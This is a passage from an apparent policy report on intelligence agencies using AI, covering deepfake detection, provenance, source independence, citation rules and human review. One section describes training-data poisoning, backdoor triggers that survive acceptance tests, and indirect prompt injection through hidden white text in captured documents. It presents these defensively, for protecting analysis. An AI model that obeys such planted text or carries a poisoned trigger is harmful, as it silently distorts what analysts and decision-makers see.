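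A valid provenance record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) makes clear that this doesn't prove the content is true. If a news agency signs a photograph of tanks, the analyst knows whose photograph it is but still has to decide how far to trust the agency. The tanks could also be inflatable decoys, even if the photograph is authentic and unaltered.

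How far provenance can be trusted also depends on the signing device. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that an ordinary offline camera or recorder can't provide high-confidence provenance. They want manufacturers to build in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware that are harder to tamper with. The newest version of the standard lets a certificate show how secure the signing device was. An early version had a more basic flaw, according to the NSA guidance, because checking software accepted certificates that people had issued to themselves.

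A missing provenance record proves very little. Content Credentials are voluntary, many devices don't support them, and people may leave them out to protect their privacy. The NSA guidance warns that a lack of provenance information "should not automatically make media less trustworthy". Most secret material will never have any, because people don't digitally sign the calls that intelligence services intercept, and an agent who photographs a document has good reason not to record where and when. The absence of an "AI-made" label proves equally little, because a forger can use an open-source model that doesn't add one.

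Someone can also strip a record from a file. Durable Content Credentials guard against this by adding an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. The watermark leads back to the stored record, and the fingerprint, a code calculated from the file's content, helps to find matching copies. Young and colleagues favour linking the signed record to a watermark, and consider fingerprints useful mainly to forensic specialists. Microsoft helped to found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but Young and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses. They expect sophisticated opponents, including states, to be able to remove or undermine all these protections.

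An opponent may also want to make a real picture look fake. The Microsoft study describes one "reversal" attack in which an attacker puts a genuine photograph into an AI tool to generate a similar image. A detector correctly identifies the new image as synthetic, and the attacker uses that result to discredit the original. Analysts should therefore find the earliest copy of a disputed picture and make sure that any verdict refers to that file.

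Agencies can begin by preventing their own systems from stripping provenance records when they import or convert files. Networks without an internet connection also need stored copies of the certificates that verify signatures. The NSA guidance suggests that satellite operators add credentials to their images, perhaps through software updates to equipment already in use. That would help an agency that buys commercial images of the border, if it trusts the company that signs them.

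### How well detectors recognise AI-made material

If an item has no signed record, an agency may use a detector, which is software that estimates whether AI made the item. Detectors often fail on generators they have not met before. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 ready-made image detectors on 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, using equal numbers of real and AI-made pictures. The best detector scored 55 per cent, when guessing would score 50. Twelve of the fifteen classified nearly everything as real, including at least 88 per cent of the fakes, which would have falsely reassured an analyst who relied on them.

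Retraining on about 12,700 pictures from the new collection raised the share of fakes that one detector, AIDE, recognised from 0.1 per cent to 88 per cent. Ding and colleagues also built a small detector that reached 88.5 per cent accuracy overall. But the training pictures came from the same 26 generators as the test pictures. According to *GenSyn10* (2026), detectors learn the traces of particular generators, and a generator with a new design leaves different traces.

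A newer detector, FOX, did much better. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), it scored 93.4 out of 100 on 14 generators released after December 2024, against 96.1 on a wider set of 33. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real picture. This is strong evidence that detectors can work on images from some new generators. But an analyst usually has one picture and needs a threshold for calling it fake, and AUC is not the accuracy rate at that threshold. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports that some audio detectors with respectable AUC scores still had high error rates.

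Forged documents may be harder to spot than forged scenes. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) cites research in which detectors did clearly worse on images full of text. This matters to intelligence agencies because written orders often reach them as photographs of pages.

Results for speech vary even more. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight ready-made detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems. It reported each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate when the threshold is set so that the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings wrongly rejected. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The best detector's rate was 29 per cent, and four of the eight had rates between 47 and 58 per cent. No detector got below 41 per cent on one system that converts one speaker's voice into another's.

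When Sharma and Wang compressed the fakes as MP3 files, the best detector's error rate rose from 27 to 48 per cent. Adding white noise cut the rate to 17 per cent, but they seem to have added it only to the fakes, so the detector may simply have been separating noisy clips from clean ones. That would not help with intercepts, where genuine calls are noisy too.

*Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports far better results for its detector, which had an average error rate of 1.5 per cent across 14 established test sets. The developers attribute this to training on varied recordings, including deliberately degraded ones. But an average can hide large differences between voice-cloning models. In *RVCBench* (2026), one detector's equal error rate was 0 per cent on one model and 57 per cent on another. An agency rarely knows which model a forger used, so it should look at a detector's worst results as well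 as its average.

Signed records and watermarks are least promising for text. Signed records work only in formats that can hold them, such as PDFs, and paraphrasing can remove a watermark, according to Young and colleagues. Watermark detection is also less reliable on short texts, and a military order may be only two sentences long. Even a correct finding that AI wrote a text might not mean it is fake, because a minister's staff could have used a chatbot to polish a real order. The team will usually learn more by asking how the text was obtained and whether its unit names, abbreviations and reference numbers fit its supposed source.

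The Microsoft study speculates that good proprietary detectors could reach about 95 per cent accuracy on content from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Under deliberate attack, some detectors have caught fewer than 30 per cent of fakes. The study also notes that people trust a better detector more, so the fakes it misses do more damage. False alarms are harmful too, because a detector could label a real attack order as fake, and most alarms will be false if fakes are rare. A detector's score is therefore a reason to examine an item more closely, but it is too weak to establish on its own whether the item is genuine.

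### How false material reaches a model

An opponent can deceive an analyst indirectly by feeding false material to an AI model through its training data, pages it retrieves while answering, or text it mistakes for instructions.

Contaminating training data, known as poisoning, can be cheap. Some large collections are lists of web addresses, so a later user downloads whatever is at those addresses that day. If an address has lapsed, someone else can buy it and replace the content. NSA guidance puts the cost of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 for many collections and as little as $60 for some. It also cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia by editing pages just before the site takes its scheduled copies. Hashes defeat the first method, because a user can discard any file that no longer matches its hash, but they don't help with Wikipedia, where the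 false edit is already in the published copy.

Poisoning can also create a hidden trigger. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or pattern, so it could pass an acceptance test and still ignore every call in which supply officers use an agreed phrase.

A model trained on clean data may still find planted web pages. An analyst who asks a search tool about fuel shortages may get a false story that an opponent published that morning. For developers who train models on web data, the NSA guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear on many sites, because controlling many sites is difficult. This protection is weaker against an opponent who can fill fifty sites with reworded versions of one story in an afternoon.

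A captured document could contain hidden text that a model mistakes for instructions, such as a line in white letters on a white background with an instruction to leave a certain unit out of the summary. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. It is more dangerous when an AI agent can act on the false instruction, for example by sending a message or deleting a record. Agencies can reduce the risk by exposing hidden text before a model reads a document and by limiting what the model can do with untrusted material.

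#### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Some evidence suggests that these attacks already happen. NCSC-NZ says that opponents "are already poisoning AI training data", that research from 2025 found several organisations had been victims, and that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing sites undetected. NCSC-NZ names no victims and gives no numbers, so its account doesn't show how common poisoning is or whether it has affected an intelligence agency.

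Two Vanderbilt University researchers spent months studying internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese state. In *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (The Cipher Brief, 2026), they say the company built a system that uses AI-generated personas to shape opinion abroad. An open-source intelligence tool that counts each persona as a separate source would greatly overstate the support for a story.

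Fake pictures are easier to document. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites fact-checks that identified AI-made images of aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport and, in February 2026, of Jeffrey Epstein beside a pool with prominent figures. Fact-checkers caught these fakes, but they might never examine more careful forgeries of less famous subjects.

When a model starts to perform badly, the agency using it must decide whether someone has attacked it. According to the NSA guidance, gradual change usually means that the incoming data have changed naturally, while abrupt change is more likely to mean an attack. This rule of thumb is a sensible place to start, but a patient opponent could add false material slowly.

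#### The records that Directive 505 requires

An agency investigating a suspected attack needs to know what went into the model. The model registry that ODNI's Directive 505 requires is meant to help. The IC's minimum standards for documenting training data must at least cover synthetic data, augmented data (such as rotated copies of a photograph) and imputed data (estimates that fill gaps). Without such records, an agency might not know, for example, that half of its tank photographs were artificial.

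Agencies may train models only on synthetic data or on data they obtained and used lawfully. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must issue guidance on training data that may contain commercial or public information, intellectual property or information about Americans. Where feasible, systems should also apply the original data's restrictions to the output. These rules help an agency trace a bad source, but lawful, well-documented data can still be false.

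Commercial suppliers may not provide equally detailed records. The NSA guidance advises buyers to seek certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised material, but this covers only contamination that the supplier has noticed. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach to all the data an AI system uses, not just its training data.

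### Three reports or one?

Repetition can mislead a team even when every document is genuine. Suppose the analysts put the odds that the army is preparing an attack at 1 to 1. They receive three reports that the 4th Brigade has drawn extra fuel. Each report is four times as likely to reach them if the army is preparing an attack as it would be if the army weren't.

If the reports are independent, the analysts multiply the odds by four for each one, so the odds are 1 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. The probability that the army is preparing an attack is then 64 divided by 65, or about 98 per cent. If all three reports repeat one original, the analysts may multiply by four only once, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80 per cent. The chance that the army isn't preparing an attack is then one in five rather than one in 65.

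The difference grows if an original report proves to be forged. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the forgery itself is not evidence either way.

| What the three documents are | Odds of an attack | Probability | After an original with no other support proves forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 64 to 1 | 98% | 16 to 1, or 94% |
| Two independent reports and a copy of one of them | 16 to 1 | 94% | 4 to 1, or 80% |
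| Three copies of one report | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1 to 1, or 50% |

Analysts often don't know whether reports are independent. Suppose an analyst receives three reports, each of which had an 80 per cent chance of arriving if an attack was coming and a 20 per cent chance if it wasn't. If the reports are equally likely to be independent or all copies of one source, the odds of an attack are about 6.3 to 1, or 86 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if they are known to be independent. The figure is lower because copies repeat the same mistake, whereas three independent sources would all be wrong together less than 1 per cent of the time.

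An AI summary can make one source look like several. Suppose a fuel driver phones his cousin about a delivery, and the NSA intercepts the call. The cousin tells a local news site, which quotes "a witness", and an allied intelligence service then cites the site. A model might write, "An intercept, a press report and an allied service all indicate that the 4th Brigade drew extra fuel." Each part matches a document, so a claim-by-claim check would find no error, even though all three reports come from the same driver.

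Summarising also removes clues that reports share a source. An analyst who reads the originals may notice that all three misspell the depot's name in the same way, but a model will probably correct the spelling. The analyst could then mistake another agency's AI summary of the call for a fourth source. Directive 505 requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security or the protection of sources prevents it. An analyst who sees such a label knows to look for the original reports.

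The NSA guidance recommends several ways to detect near-duplicates in training data, and an agency could use them to find copies among incoming reports. These methods work well when reports share wording, but they won't show that two differently worded reports came from the same driver. The analyst should therefore ask the model to list who saw or heard each event, who passed it on and where that chain is unknown. The analyst can then write "one driver, through three channels" in the summary. If the chain is unknown, the analyst should not count the report as independent.

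### From intake to recall

An agency can combine these checks in a five-step protocol. Most items would go through only the first two steps.

1. **Automatic checks at intake.** Software holds the item on an isolated system, calculates its hash, checks any signature, and looks for malware, hidden text and near-duplicates. It records who supplied the item, when and by what route.
2. **Grading by the analyst.** The analyst records separate judgements on whether the item is genuine, whether its content is true and whether the file is unaltered, with a reason for each.
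3. **Referral to the expert cell.** The analyst refers an item if a judgement would change were it fake, and if it either shows an unexplained warning sign or is the only strong evidence for that judgement.
4. **A written verdict.** The cell reports what it examined, what it found, how certain it is and what it could not test.
5. **Recall.** If an item proves false, the agency finds everything that relied on it, corrects those products and tells their readers.

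NCSC-NZ recommends quarantining and testing outside data before it enters internal systems. The intake record also fits existing American rules. ODNI's Directive 504, *Intelligence Community Data Management*, requires agencies to catalogue their data, apply common tags once ODNI has set them, and name staff accountable for managing the data. It allows agencies up to 30 days to plan how to manage data that arrive unexpectedly. But a model could summarise the general's recording within a minute of its arrival, so the agency would need to make the intake record at once.

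NATO's long-established scheme rates a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. It does not grade the authenticity of the file, so a report from an excellent agent could receive a high rating even if someone had altered the attachment. Grading the file separately prevents this common confusion between a reliable source and an authentic file. If urgent material reaches a model before an analyst has graded it, the output should carry a visible note that its sources are unchecked.

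The wording of a verdict matters because a busy reader may remember only "authentic". For the general's recording, the cell might write: "The recording is likely genuine. The voice matches four known recordings, and the background noise is continuous. The cell had only a compressed copy and has not tested its detector on this language. It has no finding on whether the order was real." An analyst can then use the finding about the voice without taking it as confirmation of an invasion. The cell must also be free to answer "undetermined", or it will turn weak evidence into firm verdicts.

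When a recording turns out to be forged, recalling the summaries that used it depends on records the agency made much earlier. Directive 505 requires tracing from input to output, which should help staff find every affected summary. Staff also have to remove the file from search indexes and training collections. Deleting the file doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it, so testers must decide whether the model needs retraining. Readers of the summaries also need the revised judgement, which depends on what other evidence there is. A conclusion based on the recording and two other reports may still hold if those reports were independent, but may have little support left if they were copies of the recording.

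#### The expert cell

The cell, which the agency's leaders appoint along with its other AI specialists, needs people who can examine both a file and its history. The core team could be an image examiner, an audio examiner, a data engineer who can read logs and signatures, and a counterintelligence officer who knows how opponents plant material. For each case they would add a linguist or regional specialist and someone from the office that collected the item. The person from the collecting office knows the source best but may want the item to be genuine, so they should give evidence but not vote on the verdict. The analyst whose judgement depends on the item shouldn't vote either.

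The cell should keep its detectors up to date by collecting output from new generators and attacking its own tools. The Microsoft team reports that the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 41 to 2 per cent after the team trained its detector on attack images. Other offices may use the detectors for a first check but should not receive detailed scores without good reason, because, according to Microsoft's study, attackers who can see a detector's confidence scores can work out how to fool it.

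Automatically referring every picture a detector flags would overwhelm the cell. Ding and colleagues' detector, the most accurate in their test, wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of real pictures. If 10,000 real pictures arrived in a day, it would flag about 1,030 of them. Six examiners, each taking four hours per item, could examine 12 a day, so they would need 86 days to clear one day's false alarms. The protocol therefore refers items according to what depends on them, never because of a detector's score alone.

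Managers can also overload the cell by referring routine items so that someone else will share the blame. An opponent could overload it deliberately by sending hundreds of crude fakes shortly before one good one. The cell therefore needs a duty officer who can return weak referrals, group similar items and put the most important first. In a crisis, the officer could give a provisional answer within an hour and a full verdict later. If the president's adviser needs a briefing before either is ready, the analyst should say that the recording is unverified and explain what the judgement would be without it.

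## Writing and reviewing an assessment made with AI

Suppose the president's adviser wants two pages by evening on the threatened attack. The analyst has machine translations of 40 intercepts, an AI summary of them, a satellite photograph in which software has marked a vehicle, and a model's list of possible explanations for the army's movements. The analyst must use these to write a paper that explains what the team thinks and why, without letting the adviser mistake a machine's guess for a fact.

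### From AI output to draft

The analyst should write down a main judgement before asking a model to draft anything, then use the AI outputs to find evidence. For example, if an AI summary of an intercept mentions a fuel order, the analyst checks the intercept itself and cites it. The summary doesn't need to be cited, because it adds no information to the intercept.

Sometimes the analyst can't replace the model's output with an original source. For example, a model might process 10,000 recordings that nobody has time to hear and show that calls between supply units have doubled. The model's count is then the evidence, so the paper has to describe how the model produced it.

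Once the analyst has written the key judgements, a model can search the draft for contradictions and unsupported sentences. The analyst accepts or rejects each suggestion, a reviewer checks the result, other agencies comment and a manager signs. Software should save every version. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a disputed sentence came from the analyst, an editor or a model.

### What Standard 206-01 requires

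Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which ODNI issued on 2 December 2024, sets rules for citing public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a non-public 2017 standard and applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reports. Pangea Research notes in a guide to the standard that the 2017 version did not mention AI. The new one covers generative AI, image recognition and other machine learning.

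Every citation needs a source descriptor, a short account of what affects the source's quality. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example for a generated text, which names the platform and gives the full prompt. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists other details analysts must record about AI tools, including the model version, relevant settings, training data and performance. A citation for the team's paper might combine these parts as follows (the model and figures are invented).

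| Part of the citation | Example |
|---|---|
| Classification and type | Unclassified; generated text |
| Tool | Model Q, version 4.1, with access to local news sites |
| Title and date | "Fuel shortages in the border provinces", generated 9 March |
| Location | Saved copy in the agency's archive |
| Source descriptor | The analyst used this prompt: "List every report of a fuel shortage in the border provinces since 1 March, with the outlet and date." In the agency's tests, the model found 81% of relevant articles, and 96% of those it listed were relevant. The supplier has not published details of the training data. |

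The performance figures are more useful to a reader than the prompt. The standard's example, as Mason gives it, includes a request for citations from *National Geographic*, but that doesn't guarantee the model will supply real ones.

Pangea Research explains that the standard treats AI tools as sources, comparing a model's training data to a human source's access and its accuracy to that source's reliability. The comparison works for a model that answers from its training but works badly for one that summarises 40 intercepts, because that model has no access to events beyond the intercepts. Listing the model beside them would wrongly suggest a forty-first source. An assessment is clearer if it cites the intercepts as sources and describes the model as a method.

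If a source changes quickly and helped shape the conclusions, the standard also requires the agency to keep a copy for at least a year after issuing the product. Zubic reports longer periods for products such as National Intelligence Estimates, the IC's most formal assessments. For generated text, analysts should save both the text and the prompt. One year is short if a product is later investigated. The WMD Commission reported in 2005 on an estimate from 2002, and Britain's Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war did not report until 2016.

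When a data provider is not the original source, the citation must name the original owner and describe any changes to the data. This should help a reader notice when a commercial platform and a news site are repeating the same driver's story.

Eliot Jardines, a former head of open-source work at ODNI, said the standard makes citation easier because it gives clear examples. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Chris Rasmussen, another ODNI official, said analysts could now cite AI inferences, judgements and scores, together with how the system determined them. But because the standard deals with public and commercial information, it doesn't clearly cover an AI summary of secret intercepts. Agencies could sensibly use the same form of citation for those summaries too.

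### Telling readers that AI was involved

A citation describes one source, but readers may also need to know that AI shaped the product as a whole. ODNI's Directive 505 requires agencies to notify recipients when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice if operational needs, security, or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. For example, a notice on a translation could reveal to an ally, and to anyone spying on that ally, that the agency can process a rare dialect automatically.

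The directive doesn't define substantial influence. A spelling check clearly wouldn't count, while a model choosing which five of 40 intercepts the analyst read clearly would. For cases in between, a team could ask whether the judgement might have been different without the AI. The directive also doesn't require a record of why an agency used an exception, though a reviewer would need one.

The duty doesn't cover free public chatbots, which are exempt from most of the directive. Standard 206-01 partly makes up for this exemption by requiring analysts to cite any text from these chatbots that they rely on.

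The 2024 Framework that President Trump rescinded had a stricter rule for reports and analysis based solely on AI outputs. It prohibited agencies from issuing them without enough warning for readers to recognise this. That rule was still in force in April 2026, when the CIA announced its AI-generated report. No public replacement had appeared by early December. The overdue governance policy may contain one. Until it appears, Directive 505's notice, with its exceptions, is the closest known substitute.

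Products made entirely by AI are the simplest to label. Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, the imagery agency, said in 2025 that the agency was circulating AI-generated intelligence in a standard template, without human involvement. A fixed template helps readers recognise such products. Most assessments are harder to label because people and models have both worked on them. A label such as "AI-assisted" could mean that a model corrected a comma or that it wrote the conclusion.

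### What a score of 0.92 means

AI systems often attach a number, called the model score, to their outputs. Analysts can easily confuse this score with probability or analytic confidence. Probability is the chance that a statement about the world is true, while analytic confidence describes how well the evidence supports the judgement.

Suppose the software labels the vehicle in the photograph a fuel tanker, with a score of 0.92. The team needs to know how often such scores have been right before it writes that the vehicle is "very likely" a tanker, even though 92 per cent falls within that term's range. Testers find 200 earlier detections with scores between 0.90 and 0.94, of which 150 were tankers and 50 were water trucks, which look similar from above. In the tests, a score in this range therefore corresponded to a probability of 75 per cent.

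The test photographs contained equal numbers of tankers and water trucks, but the analysts expect two water trucks for every tanker near this border. In the tests, a score of about 0.92 tripled the odds of a tanker, from even to 3 to 1. Near the border, the odds start at 1 to 2, so the same score raises them to 3 to 2, a probability of 60 per cent. This assumes that the software works as well there as it did in the tests.

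The adviser, however, asked about an attack. Suppose the analysts put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent if the vehicle is a tanker and 35 per cent if it carries water. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50 plus 0.4 × 35, or 44 per cent.

Next the analyst turns these figures into words. American analysts use the terms in Directive 203. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick and a separate Analytical Confidence Rating, as Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*.

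| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

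At 60 per cent, the vehicle is "likely" a tanker on both scales. At 44 per cent, an attack is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so the same estimate could reassure one government and alarm the other. Because the figures behind the estimate are rough, an American team could reasonably choose "roughly even chance" instead. If the two countries share the paper, it should include the percentage range.

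The passage on the vehicle might read: "Based on one satellite photograph, the vehicle near the border is likely a fuel tanker. Confidence in this judgement is low, because water trucks look similar and their number in the area is uncertain. Software made the identification, and an imagery analyst could not confirm it or rule it out." The first sentence gives the result, its probability and the source, as *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) suggests. The score of 0.92 belongs in an endnote, next to the test record that explains it.

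Probability and confidence can change independently. A second, clearer photograph would raise confidence whichever vehicle it showed, but would raise the probability of a tanker only if it showed one.

The same caution applies when a chatbot writes that it is "90 per cent sure", since that figure is also a model score. Dreslin and Baweja (2025) report in *Yes, No, Maybe So* that researchers are developing systems that quantify and express their uncertainty for analysts. An agency would still have to compare those figures with results on its own material before putting them in an assessment.

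### The nine standards, one by one

A draft can have correct citations and careful probabilities but still break other rules of tradecraft. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), Gerald McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, set out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of Directive 203's nine standards, but he did not test any tool against them.

The first of the two requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. McMahon gives the example of a spy suspect who drives through red lights and goes the wrong way down a one-way street. Summarising this as driving "evasively" replaces the facts with an interpretation. He wants the tool to report the facts, cite them, and explain any interpretation separately. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should change its conclusion.

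The second standard requires an analysis of alternatives. McMahon wants each alternative to be plausible, with its assumptions stated and an explanation of why it is weaker than the main judgement.

Current models can do much of what an assessment requires, including keeping to a format and producing plausible alternatives. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes systems that write search queries, combine information from varied sources and draft preliminary reports. It is harder to know whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its conclusion. A reviewer can test this by removing the report the model cited as decisive and running the request again. If the conclusion stays the same, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

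The table extends the comparison to all nine standards. The entries are judgements about current models, and an agency would need to check them against its own tools.

| Standard | Where AI can help | What it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe sources and methods | Finds missing endnotes and source details | Cites a passage that doesn't support the sentence |
| 2. Explain uncertainty | Finds vague or inconsistent probability terms | Presents a model score as a probability |
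| 3. Separate evidence, assumptions and judgements | Labels each sentence for the analyst to check | Turns a fact into an interpretation while summarising |
| 4. Consider alternatives | Adds explanations the team missed | Offers several versions of one idea |
| 5. Be relevant to the reader | Produces versions for different officials | Answers an easier question, or suits the reader's opinions |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | Finds contradictions and missing steps | Makes a weak argument read well |
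| 7. Explain changes of view | Compares the draft with years of earlier papers | Repeats an old judgement because so many papers contain it |
| 8. Be accurate | Catches wrong dates, units and sums | Spreads one error to every team that uses the model |
| 9. Use effective visuals | Draws maps and timelines from data | Misplaces a unit, or produces an image that readers take for evidence |

AI is safest with standards 2, 6 and 7 when a person has written the draft and the model only compares it with a rule or an earlier text. It does the most harm to standard 3, because once a summary has mixed facts with interpretation, the analyst can separate them only by going back to the originals.

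Directive 203 also has broader requirements, including objectivity and political independence. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit asks how anyone could verify that a language model meets them. One partial test would be to give the model the same facts about two countries twice, swapping the countries' names the second time, and see whether its judgement changes without a good reason.

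McMahon proposed adding a rule to Directive 203 that analysts using generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still dates the directive to 2015, and there is no public sign that ODNI has adopted his wording. Directive 505, issued seven months after his paper, partly achieves his aim by making staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI. It also requires agencies, where relevant, to design AI so that staff can follow the rules on analysis and sourcing.

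### How British officials reacted to AI-based intelligence

The officials who read these assessments may not know how to interpret a statement that AI contributed. Hughes and colleagues studied this for the Alan Turing Institute between June 2023 and January 2024. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for British ministers and senior officials, sponsored the study. The researchers reviewed earlier work and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with a fictional threat to an election, using outputs from an imaginary classifier.

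Officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to establish their causes. They were more willing to trust AI-based findings that non-AI sources supported. They wanted strong assurance that a system worked and was secure before basing major decisions on it. Their technical knowledge varied greatly.

Their caution about causes is still reasonable, even though models have improved, because a cause is harder to check than a tank in a photograph. Their preference for corroboration is also sensible if the other source is independent.

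The exercise was too small to measure how much a mention of AI changes a decision, and it used only one scenario. Hughes and colleagues also warn that officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The study is better evidence of the questions officials ask than of how they would act in a real crisis.

Hughes and colleagues argue that avoiding AI carries its own risk, because analysts who ignore it may miss important patterns and so fail to meet the British standard of comprehensive coverage. They want the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets British analytic standards, to define common terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for mentioning AI to decision-makers. They also recommend training for analysts and officials, and formal accreditation of AI systems.

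Their most useful recommendation for writers is to give every reader an assessment in plain language and let those with more expertise ask for details of the system's performance and limitations. The researchers also suggest short, optional expert briefings just before meetings on major decisions that depend on AI. But because the briefings are optional, the officials who know least about AI may not attend.

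### How much to disclose

A proposal published by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, goes much further than a layered approach. Any document written with generative AI would carry a prominent notice and a statement that someone had verified the generated information. Its author would also cite each generated passage. These aims are similar to those of the National Intelligence University professor who wanted analysts to record their prompts and mark what AI contributed.

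The best argument for full disclosure is that analysts may not notice how much a model has influenced them. If they report only the model's contributions that they consider important, they may omit the list of explanations that framed the whole debate. A complete record lets a reviewer find it. McMahon also points out that analysts may not know that AI processed their material before they received it. A label recording AI processing therefore has to stay with the data from one office to the next.

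However, full disclosure takes time. Describing 60 requests for one paper, at two minutes each, would take an analyst two hours. Under ODNI's Directive 206, analysts should give enough sourcing information while "avoiding exhaustive source listings". Prompts can also be sensitive, because they show what an agency is looking for and what it doesn't know.

Readers may also ignore an AI label or give it too much weight. If 95 of every 100 papers carry the same label, an adviser learns almost nothing from it about a particular paper and will probably stop reading the label. Other readers may distrust anything made with AI. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a decision-maker who dismisses an output because a different AI system has recently failed in public.

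The team can avoid most of these drawbacks by recording everything and showing each reader only what they need. Software saves all prompts, outputs and edits automatically. Where a model's output serves as evidence, an endnote identifies the model and gives its test results. The main text mentions AI only where it could have changed a judgement, and then specifies what it did, as in the passage about the tanker. A short general notice can meet Directive 505's requirement for the product as a whole. The analyst still decides what could have changed a judgement, so someone else has to check that decision against the record.

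### The reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should not have helped to write the draft and needs access to its sources and saved AI outputs. Ten checks cover the main risks:

1. Identify the few sentences on which the conclusion depends, and read the original passages behind them.
2. Compare every name, date, number and "not" in those sentences with the originals.
3. Make sure that no AI summary counts as an additional source, and that reports described as independent really are.
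4. Confirm that someone has authenticated any item that would change the conclusion if it were fake.
5. Compare the final judgement with the one the analyst wrote first, and ask what changed it.
6. Check that model scores, probabilities and confidence are separate, and that each probability has a reason behind it.
7. Look for the strongest evidence against the conclusion, including a sample of what the AI left out.
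8. Ask the analyst to explain the reasoning aloud, without the model's text.
9. Check the AI citations, the notice to readers and the saved records, including the reason for any exception.
10. Assume that the assessment has proved wrong, and ask which AI contribution would be the most likely cause.

The last check is a small version of the "pre-mortem" that McMahon recommends for the whole IC. He suggests that one committee write scenarios for how analysts would use AI, and that another work out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

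If time is short, the reviewer should start with the first two checks, since a wrong date in a key sentence does more harm than an incomplete endnote. The manager's signature should apply only to the version the reviewer checked. If someone later asks a model to shorten the paper to one page for the adviser, the reviewer has to compare the new version with the signed one, because the model may have dropped a "not" and reversed the meaning of a sentence.

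## Keeping human control once the system is in use

A reviewer approves one version of one assessment, but the AI systems behind it keep running on new data, and sometimes in new versions. Whether people still control those systems depends on ordinary working conditions. For example, a linguist who reviews the calls that a classifier flags as signs of an attack needs the recording as well as the flag, enough time to play it, a good knowledge of the dialect, and the authority to reject the flag without asking anyone. If she reports that the classifier has started to flag every mention of diesel, someone must be able to stop the classifier that day.

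One missing condition can make the others useless. A linguist who has a whole morning can't properly challenge an output that comes with only a score of 0.92, and a manager who doesn't understand the language will probably approve whatever arrives. Authority is the hardest condition to judge from written rules, so it helps to ask what happened to the last analyst who delayed a briefing because of a suspect output. If nobody has rejected an output for six months, the system may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. Planting errors in the output can show whether staff still catch them.

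The White House's Memorandum 11 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. The definition doesn't mention the linguist's time or skill, so each agency has to provide for those itself.

### What Directive 505 guarantees

Under ODNI's Directive 505, intelligence staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings "when appropriate". The word "replace" is useful because it lets an analyst substitute a correct translation for a bad one instead of only striking it out. But the directive doesn't specify who decides when a challenge is appropriate, and a manager could easily refuse one because a briefing is an hour away. An agency can close this gap with its own rule that gives the decision to the analyst and requires any manager who overrules the analyst to sign for it.

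An agency must give 30 days' notice of a change that could harm another agency's work only if it expects the change. It must report an unexpected change "as soon as practicable". The IC's chief AI officer may share either notice with the other agencies' officers and help them deal with the consequences.

That rule does not require anyone to tell analysts when the system they use changes. It may not apply at all if an agency replaces a translation model that only its own staff use. The agency should therefore tell users briefly, before each change, what will be different and which kinds of output need extra care. A notice on the screen where analysts open the tool would reach more of them than an email.

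### When there are too many flags

Suppose the classifier flags 2,400 calls a day and a proper check takes four minutes. Checking every flag would take 160 hours a day, or about 27 analysts if each can give it six hours. Five analysts would have only 45 seconds for each flag, and many of the calls last longer than that. The agency could still truthfully report that a person reviews every flag. If traffic tripled on the eve of an attack, when review matters most, the time would fall to 15 seconds.

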